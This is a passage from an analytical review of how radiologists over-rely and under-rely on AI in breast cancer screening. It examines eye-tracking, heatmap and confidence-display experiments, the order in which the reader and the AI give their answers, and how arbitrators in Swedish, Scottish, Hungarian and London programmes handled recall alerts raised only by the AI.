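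In both experiments, the reading without AI always came first. People may look less thoroughly at images they have seen before, even if they don't remember them. Matsumoto and colleagues used the opposite order, having three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes drawn to imitate AI marks and then, at least two weeks later, without the boxes. Where a box correctly marked a nodule or mass, coverage of the lungs was about 10 percentage points higher with the boxes, the reverse of the Dutch result.

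In both the Dutch and the chest X-ray experiments, readers covered more of the image the first time they saw it. Session order could therefore explain both results, although Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that marks affect search differently in different kinds of image. Dwell time is better evidence that AI marks have an effect, because readers in both experiments looked at the lesions for longer with marks, whichever session came first.

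The order of the readings is a less convincing explanation for the fall in sensitivity in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Having seen the images before would be more likely to help readers find cancers than to make them miss nearly half of those they had already found. But no group read the cases twice unaided, so we can't tell how much readers' willingness to recall patients would have changed without AI.

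The small size of the gaze effect is a bigger problem for Pesapane's explanation. The fixation rate fell by about 6%, which over a 25-second reading means 11 fixations instead of 12. If readers found cancers in proportion to the number of fixations, sensitivity would have fallen from 71% to about 66%, but it fell to 39%. The average may include a few readings in which someone skipped the important area altogether. The location of the lost fixations matters more than their number, and the fixation rate doesn't measure location.

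The readers may instead have looked at the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them. Alberdi and colleagues suggested this about the older software, and it would explain why recalls changed so much while gaze changed so little. When the radiologists in the Dutch experiment read without AI, more than half of the cancers they missed were decision errors, so the AI could have influenced many of their judgements without affecting how they searched.

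Researchers need to know how long each reader looked at each missed cancer, with and without AI, to choose between the explanations. A reminder to complete the search before consulting the AI might help readers who stopped looking at the cancers, but it would do little for those who looked and then deferred to the AI.

Gommers has since run an experiment that could provide this evidence. Nine Dutch radiologists read a set of mammograms on which the AI made many errors. When the AI was wrong, they were worse at telling cancers from healthy cases with it than without it. She plans to analyse their eye movements next.

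The readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment also had little previous exposure to AI. With practice they might learn where it fails, or they might see it succeed so often that they check less. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Harvard Medical School argue that researchers need to study how experience with these tools changes readers' behaviour.

### When a narrower search helps and when it harms

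A reader has about half a minute for each examination, so extra time on one area usually means less for the others. When the AI marks a cancer, the reader spends more time on it and is less likely to overlook it, but a cancer the AI has not marked gets less attention, especially if marks elsewhere draw the reader away. A conspicuous mark may also lead people to stop searching too soon, a possibility that *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* connects with medical image screening.

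*The message matters* calls this pattern, with fewer misses when the marks are correct and more when they are absent, an over-reliance effect.

Whether readers find more cancers overall therefore depends on how many the AI misses. In the Dutch experiment, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 6 percentage points for cancers in the AI's highest category. In the NHS experiment, it fell by 32 points for cancers the AI missed. If both figures applied to the same readers, the AI would lower their overall sensitivity once it missed more than about 16% of cancers. If it missed 8%, as MammoScreen does according to its maker's figures, sensitivity would still rise, but by about 3 points. This is a rough illustration because the two figures come from different programs and readers, and the 32-point fall is based on only 14 cancers.

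Taib and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They add that this should not increase the number of marks, since median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. These aims conflict unless the program improves, because lowering the threshold to miss fewer cancers also adds marks. Lunit's threshold in this experiment was already only 10 out of 100.

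Readers also differ in how much a missing mark affects them. Matsumoto and colleagues included 12 chest X-rays on which a nodule or mass had no box and no false box appeared elsewhere. One radiologist judged 8 correctly in the session without boxes but only 2 in the session with them, while the other two did slightly better with boxes. The radiologist who did worse went along with the boxes, or their absence, on about 95% of all the images, compared with 71% and 77% for the others. On the correctly marked images, this radiologist's gaze covered slightly more of the lungs in the session with boxes, so checking gaze coverage on those images would not have revealed the problem.

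## Experiments with heatmaps, displayed confidence and reading order

Readers follow some wrong AI results and dismiss some correct ones, so researchers have tried changing what readers see and when they see it. The software can add a heatmap, a percentage, a label for how reliable the result is, or a note that the first reader was an AI. It can also withhold its result until the reader has formed an opinion. These changes improve reliance only if readers reject more wrong results without also rejecting more correct ones, and few experiments have measured both.

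### What a Grad-CAM heatmap shows

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a common way to make heatmaps. It works on a convolutional neural network, a program that passes an image through successive layers of small pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a set of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern, such as a spiky edge, appears in each part of the image.

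Grad-CAM starts from the network's score for one answer, for example "malignant". For every cell of every feature map, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. The average gradient across a map becomes that map's weight. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero:

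heat in a cell = the larger of 0 and the sum, over all maps, of (weight of the map × its value in that cell).

The software stretches this grid to the size of the mammogram and displays it in colour.

Suppose a network had only two maps, one for spiky edges with a weight of 0.5 and one for smooth outlines with a weight of −0.3. Where their values are 4 and 1, the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, and the area lights up. Where they are 0 and 3, the total is −0.9, and the area stays dark. The reader sees the 1.7 as a colour and cannot tell which pattern produced it. Real networks have hundreds of maps, many of which match nothing radiologists have named. The heatmap also sets negative totals to zero, which hides whatever counted against cancer.

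Pesapane therefore teaches residents that a heatmap shows where a program responded, not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. *Different BI-RADS breast cancer diagnosis using MobileNetV1 and vision transformer* reports that the heatmaps for malignant cases highlighted masses and clustered calcifications, and presents this as evidence that the network used medically relevant patterns. But the network could equally have been responding to a mass's edge, its brightness or its contrast with the surrounding tissue. Heatmaps are better at revealing that a program responds to something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of the image.

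### The Milan experiment

In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect readers from wrong advice. Six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, in three sessions at least a month apart. AuntMinnieEurope reports that they read first without AI, then with an AI that suggested a category similar to BI-RADS, and finally with Grad-CAM heatmaps as well. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

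The suggestion sometimes appeared before the radiologist answered and sometimes after. The published counts imply that the researchers split the 60 altered examinations evenly between the two orders, so the six readers gave 180 answers in each.

| Response to a wrong suggestion | Category alone | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Shown first, and the reader followed it | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
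| Shown second, and the reader gave up a correct first answer | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

When the AI's suggestion came first, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong categories without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The most experienced followed 30.0% without heatmaps and about one in six with them. The readers still used the AI's advice. On examinations with unaltered suggestions, their accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% unaided.

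The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. In the researchers' adjusted statistical models, the odds of following wrong advice shown first were 0.56 times their previous level. That would lower the rate from 36.1% to about 24%, not to the table's 18%.

The session with heatmaps also came last for everyone. By then the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice and had used an AI that was wrong nearly a third of the time. They may have become better at the task or warier of the suggestions. No group used the AI without heatmaps twice, which would have shown how much difference practice alone made.

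A bigger doubt concerns how the researchers created the errors. They changed the category after the program had suggested it. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it would still have highlighted a suspicious mass that they had moved to a lower category, and an attentive reader could have noticed the contradiction.

A program's own mistakes lack this clue, because the same calculation produces both the score and the map. When a program misses a cancer, the map will probably be dark there too. The Milan experiment may therefore have measured how well heatmaps help readers spot tampering, which is much easier than spotting a genuine error. A repeat experiment would remove both doubts if it used real errors, as Taib and colleagues did in their eye-tracking study, and varied the order of the sessions.

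### Other tests of heatmaps and boxes

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues avoided the problem of session order by randomly assigning radiologists to different displays. Some saw only the AI's suggested category, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open both a heatmap and a chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, colouring the areas most likely to be abnormal, so these maps too could have conflicted with a wrong category.

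The three groups made about the same number of errors. Across the whole experiment, which also included groups testing radiologists' attitudes to AI, 78% of answers were correct when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, usually before looking at the AI's suggestion, but they rarely looked at the charts for more than two seconds. Each group had only about 13 radiologists, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it does not support the large one reported from Milan.

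*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies outside radiology, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. A heatmap makes a false alarm easy to check because it shows the reader where to look, but when the AI has missed a cancer, the reader still has to search the whole breast. If the same holds for mammograms, heatmaps would help least with missed cancers, which are the most harmful errors for women.

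A small chest X-ray experiment suggests the opposite. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) analysed five radiologists' readings of the same 90 images in four sessions, one without AI and three with invented AI results. For the four cancers that the supposed AI called normal, the radiologists failed to request follow-up in 2.7% of readings without AI and 33.0% in one session with it. The rate was 20.7% in another session, in which the supposed AI drew a box around each area it called abnormal.

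The AI had called the images of these four cancers normal and drawn no boxes on them, so boxes can't have pointed the radiologists to the cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, which left more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, and the improvement amounts to two or three readings out of only 20 (five radiologists reading four images each).

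### Showing how confident the AI is

After the Cologne experiment, Thomas Dratsch told RSNA that displaying the probability of each output might reduce automation bias.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) compared a heatmap alone with a fuller display. Four radiologists classified 200 cropped mammogram images of suspicious masses as benign or malignant. They then saw a heatmap, followed by the network's answer and its certainty, and could change their minds at each step. Their accuracy was 75.0% unaided, 75.3% with the heatmap and 77.8% with the answer and certainty added. More than half of the changes they made because of the heatmap alone were wrong, against a comparison figure of 37% given by the researchers.

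These heatmaps came from a different method, which covers parts of the image and records how the score changes. They mostly highlighted the border between the mass and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists were looking for asymmetry and distortion. The network was no better than the radiologists, as its sensitivity of 76% and specificity of 70% correspond to an accuracy of about 73%, but radiologists using the full display did slightly better than either alone. The radiologists said that a certainty of 70% to 80%, together with a plausible heatmap, could persuade them to change an answer. Since the answer and the certainty appeared together, the experiment does not show how much the percentage contributed.

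Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied displayed confidence more directly, but with ultrasound images instead of mammograms. They recruited 28 American clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists and the rest oncologists and other professionals in breast cancer care. The participants classified images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten at a time, in five conditions that always came in the same order:

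- no AI;
- the AI's classification;
- the classification with a percentage for each of the three answers;
- the same with the suspected tumour marked;
- the same with areas of high and low confidence shown within the marking.

The AI was 81% accurate overall. Participants rated how much they trusted and agreed with each suggestion, and gave their own diagnosis only if they disagreed. The researchers counted a percentage of 90% or more as high confidence and anything lower as low.

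When the displayed confidence was low, participants took longer to decide. Their trust was 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than when they saw no percentage, and their agreement was 0.19 points lower. This is a sensible reaction if the percentages are informative. High displayed confidence raised trust by only 0.10 points, which could easily be due to chance, although the abstract describes a substantial increase.

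The researchers also conclude that high confidence led to over-reliance and lowered accuracy, but their figures do not support this well. They report that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (*p* = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low confidence (*p* = 0.675). (The *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large, so a smaller value is stronger evidence.) For trust and agreement, the low- and high-confidence estimates are about equally precise, so it is odd that the much larger fall in accuracy has the weaker evidence.

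The accuracy figures would fit that pattern if either the two falls or the two *p*-values had been swapped. If the falls were swapped, the participants' accuracy fell by nearly 9 points when the displayed confidence was high. If the *p*-values were swapped, the large fall came with low confidence, as might be expected, because programs tend to make more mistakes when their confidence is low. In either case, the high and low percentages belonged to different images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from the difficulty of the image.

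The richer displays did not significantly change how mentally demanding participants found the task. Stress was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale when the AI also marked the suspected tumour than when it gave only the classification. The other two displays produced smaller increases that could be due to chance.

### A number and a flag side by side

A colour or flag can affect readers more than the number beside it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. An AI gave a confidence percentage for each finding and added a red triangle if it was 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw these results with the X-ray, and the other eight saw them only after entering provisional answers.

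Radiologists who saw everything at once reported 20% of the findings with a confidence between 55% and 59%, and 48% of those between 60% and 65%. The evidence is nearly the same in both ranges, so most of the increase probably comes from the triangle. Radiologists who had already answered reported 25% and 40%, respectively.

The radiologists knew that the figures might not be true probabilities, which may have made the triangle seem a more useful guide. Mammography programs that change the colour of a score at a threshold could have a similar effect. If so, a clinic's choice of threshold affects how readers judge borderline cases even when they can see the score.

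The form of the output doesn't always matter. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, radiologists assessed nodules on lung CT scans before and after seeing an AI's results. They changed their estimated probability of cancer in 32 of 140 assessments but their follow-up advice in only 12, and the type of AI output made no significant difference to either.

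### Reading first and seeing the AI second

Pesapane says that reading the images before opening the AI's output is the easiest available protection against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The veterinary experiment supports this but also showed a drawback.

| Result | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
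| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |

The middle two rows cover only the findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree. When radiologists answered before seeing the AI's result, they were somewhat less likely to be misled by it when it was wrong, but also somewhat less likely to benefit when it was right. Taken at face value, the 4-point gain when the AI was wrong and the 2-point loss when it was right would cancel out if the AI were right two-thirds of the time. This AI was right about 94% of the time, so seeing its result immediately gave slightly better accuracy overall. However, these differences are small and uncertain, and a simple average counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad.

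The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output hardly used it. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, and these 70 were about 5% of the answers that initially disagreed with the AI. They also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. Answering first didn't noticeably lengthen the task. The order made little difference to how often radiologists reported AI-flagged findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because they looked for these carefully anyway.

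In Milan, reading the mammograms before seeing the AI's suggestions did not clearly protect readers from wrong ones. Wrong suggestions swayed them in 33.9% of cases when they had already answered and 36.1% when they hadn't, a difference of four answers. Readers could even have been swayed more often when they read first, because the 36.1% may include mistakes they would have made without AI, while the 33.9% counts only correct answers they gave up.

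The 33.9% also understates how readily readers abandoned correct answers, because its denominator appears to include cases in which their first answer was already wrong. If their first answers were right 86% of the time, as on the unaltered examinations, they abandoned nearly 40% of their correct answers, and their relative self-reliance was about 60%.

The radiologists in Milan revised much more often than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because each change felt smaller. They could move one step on a scale of suspicion, while the veterinary radiologists had to change a finding from present to absent or the reverse. Half of the Milan cases were cancers, which may also have made the readers there more willing to believe a higher category.

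Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI's output can still benefit from it. The Romanian residents studied by Cîrlig and colleagues also answered first, and the AI's output then raised their sensitivity from 72.0% to 82.3% for breasts that the experts had placed in BI-RADS Category 4 or higher.

A requirement to answer before seeing the AI's answer is a cognitive forcing function, the psychologists' term for a measure that interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* describes earlier work in which such measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed.

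Letting readers decide when to open the AI's output is a weaker version of the same idea. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues hid the suggestion behind a button. The radiologists opened it in 84% of cases, usually in the second half of their time on a case, and still followed many of the wrong suggestions. A button delays the advice, but readers can still press it before they finish searching the image or commit to an answer.

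If reading a mammogram before seeing the AI's output makes clinicians less likely to be swayed by it, the pace of screening could weaken that protection. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists' answers shifted towards an AI's predictions, and that time pressure made the shift larger. A screening reader who expects the AI's marks within seconds may look less carefully before they appear.

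Large programmes can still use this order. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that readers in the Swedish MASAI trial looked at each examination without AI marks before viewing it with them. The trial compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading, so its results don't show whether that order made a difference.

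### Training and records of disagreement

Short training has made little difference in the experiments so far. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues randomly assigned some radiologists to watch a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, while others watched no video. The groups made similar numbers of errors. In the lung CT experiment, the type of introductory tutorial didn't significantly affect the radiologists' assessments either.

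General warnings may fail because they don't identify which results a reader should doubt. Pesapane and colleagues in Milan propose more specific training that covers common AI failures and real cases where the human and the AI disagreed. Conti and colleagues also recommend targeted training, alongside standard workflows and explainable AI. None of the experiments described here compared readers with and without such training.

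These experiments also did not test Pesapane's proposal to log every disagreement. A log would show a department where its program fails, and it might make readers think harder because they would have to write down a reason. Dratsch similarly suggests that people who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias.

Bernstein and colleagues' results suggest that keeping the AI's result on record could have the opposite effect. They told the radiologists in some sessions that the result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. On the eight healthy patients whom the AI wrongly called abnormal, the radiologists requested unnecessary follow-up in 86.0% of readings when they believed the result would be kept and 80.5% when they believed it would be deleted, a difference of about two readings in 40. For missed cancers, the figures were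 33.0% and 26.7%, a gap that could be due to chance.

Still, a radiologist who knows that an overruled alert will stay on file has a reason to defer to the AI. A department could log disagreements separately from patients' records, which might let it learn from them without adding to that pressure. To test this, it could randomly assign readers to a separate log, an entry in the patient's file or no log, then compare how often each group overruled the AI and how often it was right to do so.

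## Correct AI alerts that readers overruled

When a screening programme uses AI as a separate reader, arbitrators decide whether to recall women whom only the AI flagged. In Stockholm, Aberdeen and a group of Hungarian clinics, they recalled fewer than 1 in 20 of these women. Most of the dismissed alerts were probably false alarms, but some women whose alerts are dismissed do have cancer. Such cases are the main evidence that clinicians rely on AI too little.

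Overruling an AI alert on a woman who turns out to have cancer shows under-reliance only if the evidence at the time put her chance of cancer above the level at which the programme recalls. An arbitrator who dismisses a visible, suspicious mass because only the AI marked it has relied on the AI too little. But dismissing a mark on normal tissue is reasonable, even if a cancer appears elsewhere in the breast two years later. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know where the mark was, whether anything was visible there, and how many healthy women had similar marks.

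### Consensus discussions in Stockholm

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and Lunit's software each read mammograms from 55,581 women without knowing the others' results. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. During the discussion, they could see the AI's score for the whole examination, its outline of each suspicious area and its score for each area (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). The hospital's 11 breast radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience.

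This design let the researchers work out what different pairs of readers would have found. One radiologist and the AI would have found 261 cancers with 1,556 recalls, compared with 250 cancers and 1,629 recalls for two radiologists. The radiologist and the AI flagged 21% more examinations than the two radiologists did, but a larger share of the examinations they flagged were dismissed in consensus discussions. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs, and one of the researchers had received speaker fees from the company.

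*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) then compared the decisions for 54,991 of the women according to who had flagged the examination.

| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
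| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 97 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 283 |

(The recalls add up to 1,353, although the abstract gives a total of 1,348. A difference of five would not change any of the comparisons.)

Women flagged by one radiologist were three times as likely to be recalled as women flagged only by the AI. But among the women recalled, those flagged by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the gap remains when only invasive cancers are counted, with rates of 13% for recalled women the AI had flagged and about 3% for those a radiologist had flagged.

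The gap is much smaller per flagged examination. The discussions found 19 cancers among the 1,886 examinations flagged only by AI, about twice as many as the 9 found among the 1,858 flagged only by radiologists. With so few cancers, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time.

Both counts also leave out cancers in women who were not recalled. The radiologists returned 1,800 women with AI-only flags and 1,595 with radiologist-only flags to routine screening without further tests, so any cancers among them would appear later, between screens or at the next one. The figures of 19 and 9 are therefore minimums. The researchers plan to look for interval cancers once enough time has passed.

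### Whether the AI's flags faced a stricter standard

The radiologists may have demanded stronger evidence when the flag came from the AI, and Dembrower and colleagues describe a "differential reliance". But the radiologists could also have produced these results by applying the same standard to both groups, such as recalling every woman with a chance of cancer above 3%. The AI-only group might have contained 86 women with plainly suspicious areas and 1,800 with harmless-looking ones, while the radiologist-only group contained 263 women only just above 3%. Recalled women in the AI-only group would then have cancer much more often, even if the radiologists did not distrust the AI.

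Follow-up of the 1,800 dismissed women will help to settle this. An average cancer risk of 3% would mean that 54 of them had the disease. A smaller number could still indicate that the radiologists relied too little on the AI if the cancers were concentrated among women with high AI scores, which the radiologists could see.

Readers also had a reason to hesitate over AI-only flags. Two colleagues had already looked at the images and found nothing suspicious, and the 2023 report suggests that this made a negative decision more likely. When only one radiologist had flagged the images, just one colleague and the AI had disagreed. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* also quotes the researchers' caveat that the signs on AI-flagged mammograms may be "less obvious for a radiologist".

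The trial's best evidence of under-reliance on the AI comes from examinations that two of the three readers had flagged. The discussions recalled 57% of women when both radiologists had flagged them, but only 39% when the AI and one radiologist had, even though the second group had nearly seven times as many detected cancers per flagged examination. Cancers in untested women are unlikely to close that gap, because a larger share of the second group went untested.

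The radiologists may also have given too little weight to the absence of an AI flag. They recalled 623 women whom the AI had not flagged and found 18 cancers, or about 34 healthy women recalled for each cancer. That is near the upper end of the 18 to 35 range implied by the Dutch recall data, and the ratio was presumably even higher among the weakest of these recalls. These women made up nearly half of all recalls but had fewer than 8% of the cancers. However, if the radiologists had recalled none of them, they would have missed those 18 cancers.

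The hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI in June 2023. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that recalls have since fallen by 26% and cancer detection has risen by 12.2%, and that Dembrower's colleagues were sceptical at first. With only one radiologist reading each examination first, fewer women are flagged by a radiologist but not by the AI, so the fall in recalls doesn't show that her colleagues now trust the AI more.

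### AI-only alerts in Scotland and Hungary

Other programmes have used AI to check for missed cancers after ordinary double reading. In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues ran the program Mia on mammograms from 10,889 women (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 2026). If Mia recommended recall but the human readers had decided against it, two or three senior readers reviewed the examination again with Mia's marks. Ng, Oberije and colleagues describe a similar arrangement with an earlier version of Mia at four Hungarian clinics (*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, 2023). Both teams included employees of Mia's manufacturer.

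| Programme | AI-only alerts | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 20% |
| Hungary, extended pilot | 1,024 | 22 (2.1%) | 13 | 59% |
| Hungary, routine use | 1,186 | 48 (4.0%) | 11 | 23% |

The Hungarian clinics began with a small pilot in which one senior radiologist reviewed 396 alerts and recalled six women, all of whom had cancer. A recall record with no false alarms suggests that the radiologist was too strict. Only about one in five women recalled through ordinary double reading at the same site had cancer, so some women with weaker signs would probably have been worth recalling in the pilot. In routine use, the arbitrators recalled a larger share of the women with alerts, and 23% of those recalled had cancer, close to the 19% for ordinary recalls.

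The figures in Aberdeen were also close, at 20% for recalls prompted by the AI and 22% for routine ones. This suggests that readers there applied roughly the same standard to both, but as in Stockholm, averages can't settle the question.

The Aberdeen readers had instructions to recall women with subtle changes as well as obvious ones, including changes that UK reviewers of interval cancers would class as "satisfactory with learning points". According to *Interval cancers and duty of candour*, this category covers signs that reviewers can see with hindsight.

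The readers dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 alerts, mostly for specific reasons. In 53.6% of the dismissed examinations, they saw no notable change from earlier mammograms. In another 30.2%, the marked area looked benign, and in 7.0% it contained calcified blood vessels. In only 2.4%, they saw no lesion.

The senior readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the examinations. They recalled fewer than 1% of these women, compared with about 17% of those whose review took one to two minutes. De Vries and colleagues take the quick dismissals as evidence that senior readers can assess the AI's opinion critically. That may be right, but testing it requires interval cancer counts, which are not yet known. Three of the 11 additional cancers were found in reviews of 30 seconds or less, so a quick look was sometimes enough to recognise a correct alert.

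Four of the 11 cancers had already gone to arbitration before the AI result was available, and the arbitrators had decided not to recall the women. The AI's alerts led senior readers to reconsider.

### Arbitration with Google's AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. With 39 months of follow-up, they knew which dismissed women were later diagnosed with cancer, information still missing in Stockholm and Aberdeen. They compared the two original human readers with the first reader paired with Google's AI. When Kelly and colleagues tested that AI alone, it detected more cancers than first readers.

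Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. In cases with AI, they saw the first reader's opinion and the AI's boxes, but not its scores. They could also see any previous mammograms. They had watched a ten-minute video about the AI and studied 100 examples of its results, but only one had used AI before the study.

The table shows the share of cancers flagged before arbitration and recalled after it. A next-round cancer is one that screening found about three years later.

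| | Two human readers, before | Two human readers, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Replacing the second reader with AI raised the number of interval cancers flagged before arbitration from 21 to 44 of the 136. After arbitration, only 12 of those 44 women would have been recalled, compared with 8 of the 21 when both readers were human. Arbitration therefore reduced the AI's advantage in finding cancers early from 23 cancers to 4.

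It also removed most of the false alarms. The final results with AI were at least as good as with two human readers, with a sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0% and a specificity of 96.8% against 96.5%. Sensitivity is low because the count includes cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. However, 53% more cases needed arbitration.

The arbitrators overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screen, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The arbitrators also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of healthy women.

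The arbitrators overruled about 4% of the AI's recalls for cancers found at the original screen, 76% of those for interval and next-round cancers, and 74% of those for healthy women. (These percentages are approximate, partly because one centre recalled women without arbitration if the first reader and the AI agreed.) The arbitrators were therefore good at recognising the cancers that earlier readers had found. They overruled the AI about as often for the other cancers as for healthy women, so they seem to have had almost no ability to tell correct alerts for those cancers from false ones.

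If the arbitrators had accepted all 2,400 AI recalls that they overruled, they would have recalled 93 more women with cancer and 2,307 more healthy women, or about 25 healthy women for each woman with cancer. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%.

Overruling the AI was a defensible decision for most of the women whose alerts were dismissed. Their average chance of cancer was 1.7%, a ratio of about 56 to 1, if only the cancers found at the original screen and the interval cancers are counted. Including next-round cancers lowers the ratio to 25 to 1, which might seem acceptable because it is within the range implied by the Dutch data. But next-round cancers made up more than half of the 93 cancers, and some may not have been detectable three years earlier.

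### How many of the 93 decisions were mistakes

Xi and Golden, who work at Google, write that the arbitrators "mistakenly overruled" the AI on all 93 cancers. All these decisions turned out to be wrong, since the women had or developed cancer, but fewer look mistaken given the evidence the arbitrators had.

The clearest errors involved the 13 cancers from the original screen. Earlier readers had recalled these women after reading the same mammograms, and tests had found the cancers. But distrust of AI may not have caused the errors. Across all the cancers found at the original screen, arbitrators dismissed 24 when the AI was the second reader and 26 when both readers were human. Arbitrators evidently differ in how they judge borderline images, whether the AI or a human flagged them.

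Experts had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women. In 24 of these women, the AI had marked only the cancer. In 20, it had marked the cancer and at least one harmless area. In four women with more than one cancer, it had marked one correctly and missed another. In the remaining 36, it had marked the wrong place.

Dismissing those 36 marks was reasonable if the marked tissue looked normal. Recalling the women might still have helped, because further tests sometimes reveal a cancer near the area that prompted them. Misplaced marks are much less common on cancers in general. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, an AI failed to locate only 4% of the malignant lesions in a test set. The cancers that arbitrators dismiss are harder than most for both the AI and people.

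A correctly placed mark doesn't prove that an abnormality was visible. For interval and next-round cancers, experts had marked the spot on the earlier mammogram where the cancer later appeared, and some of those spots may have looked entirely normal. The AI may have detected a faint pattern there that people can't recognise, but an arbitrator who sees only a box around normal-looking tissue can't check this.

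Reviews of other interval cancers give a rough idea of how many are visible in hindsight. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme* reports that about 20% were missed at the previous screen, usually because the changes were so subtle that readers would notice them only in hindsight. A Swiss review, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, classed 31.1% as potentially missed. At those rates, 6 to 9 of the 28 overruled interval cancers would have been visible in hindsight. The true number is probably higher, because the AI is more likely to flag a cancer that shows on the image.

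The Swiss data also show that recall doesn't guarantee a diagnosis. At the original screening, radiologists had noticed and discussed something on 26.1% of the mammograms. They had investigated 13.5% of the women further without finding the cancer. The same might have happened to some of the 93 women in London.

Overruling the AI was probably a mistake for the 13 cancers from the original screen, but probably not for most of the 36 decisions with misplaced marks. The other decisions are debatable. A panel of readers could help settle them by reviewing the marked areas alongside similar marks from healthy women, without knowing which were which. If the panel could pick out the cancers, the arbitrators should have recognised them too.

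### Why arbitrators dismissed correct marks

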